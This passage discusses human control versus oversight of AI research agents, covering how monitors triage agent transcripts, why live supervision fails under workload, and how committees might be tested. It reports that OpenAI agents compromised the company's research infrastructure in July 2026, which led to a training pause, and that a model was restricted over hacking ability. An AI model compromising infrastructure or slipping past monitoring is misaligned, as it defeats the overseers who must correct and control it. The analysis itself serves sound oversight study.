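All these grounds assume that a person who keeps a decision really makes it. Manheim and Homewood doubt that this is usually true, and they distinguish control from oversight, which laws often treat as the same. Control prevents failures through methods that operate before or while a system acts, such as a spending limit, a sealed test environment or a person who can block an action. Oversight is review after the event, or supervision at the level of management and policy, which finds failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid them. Human oversight in the broader sense of Article 14 of the EU AI Act involves both.

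For the weak-supervision project, limiting the agents' computing budget would be control, and auditing their results afterwards would be oversight. An audit happens too late to prevent a harmful experiment, and an alarm can prevent one only if somebody can act on it in time.

Manheim and Homewood argue that live supervision also requires the supervisor to understand what the system is doing. They give the example of language models that edit complex software. Engineers can test the changes, but watching them happen achieves little, because even the people developing the software often don't know what a change will affect. Supervisors also get bored, lose their skills and stop responding to frequent alerts.

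The amount of work makes this worse. In October, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 workdays' worth of work a day for each researcher, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who did nothing but watch would have less than 11 seconds for each minute of agent work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest priority go to people. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time staff. The people who read the 50 depend on the system that ranked them, though these may well be the right ones to read.

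This is a strong case against asking people to approve every step, but a weaker one against letting them choose problems and define success, because a laboratory makes far fewer of those decisions and can usually spend a week on one. But if a committee approves an agent's research plan without understanding the alternatives, its approval is only a formality. A laboratory could test its committee by including some plans with known faults and counting how many the committee rejects.

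People at OpenAI used their power to stop work in the summer of 2026. In July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted where its Astra model could run after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restriction hardly changed how much training OpenAI did.
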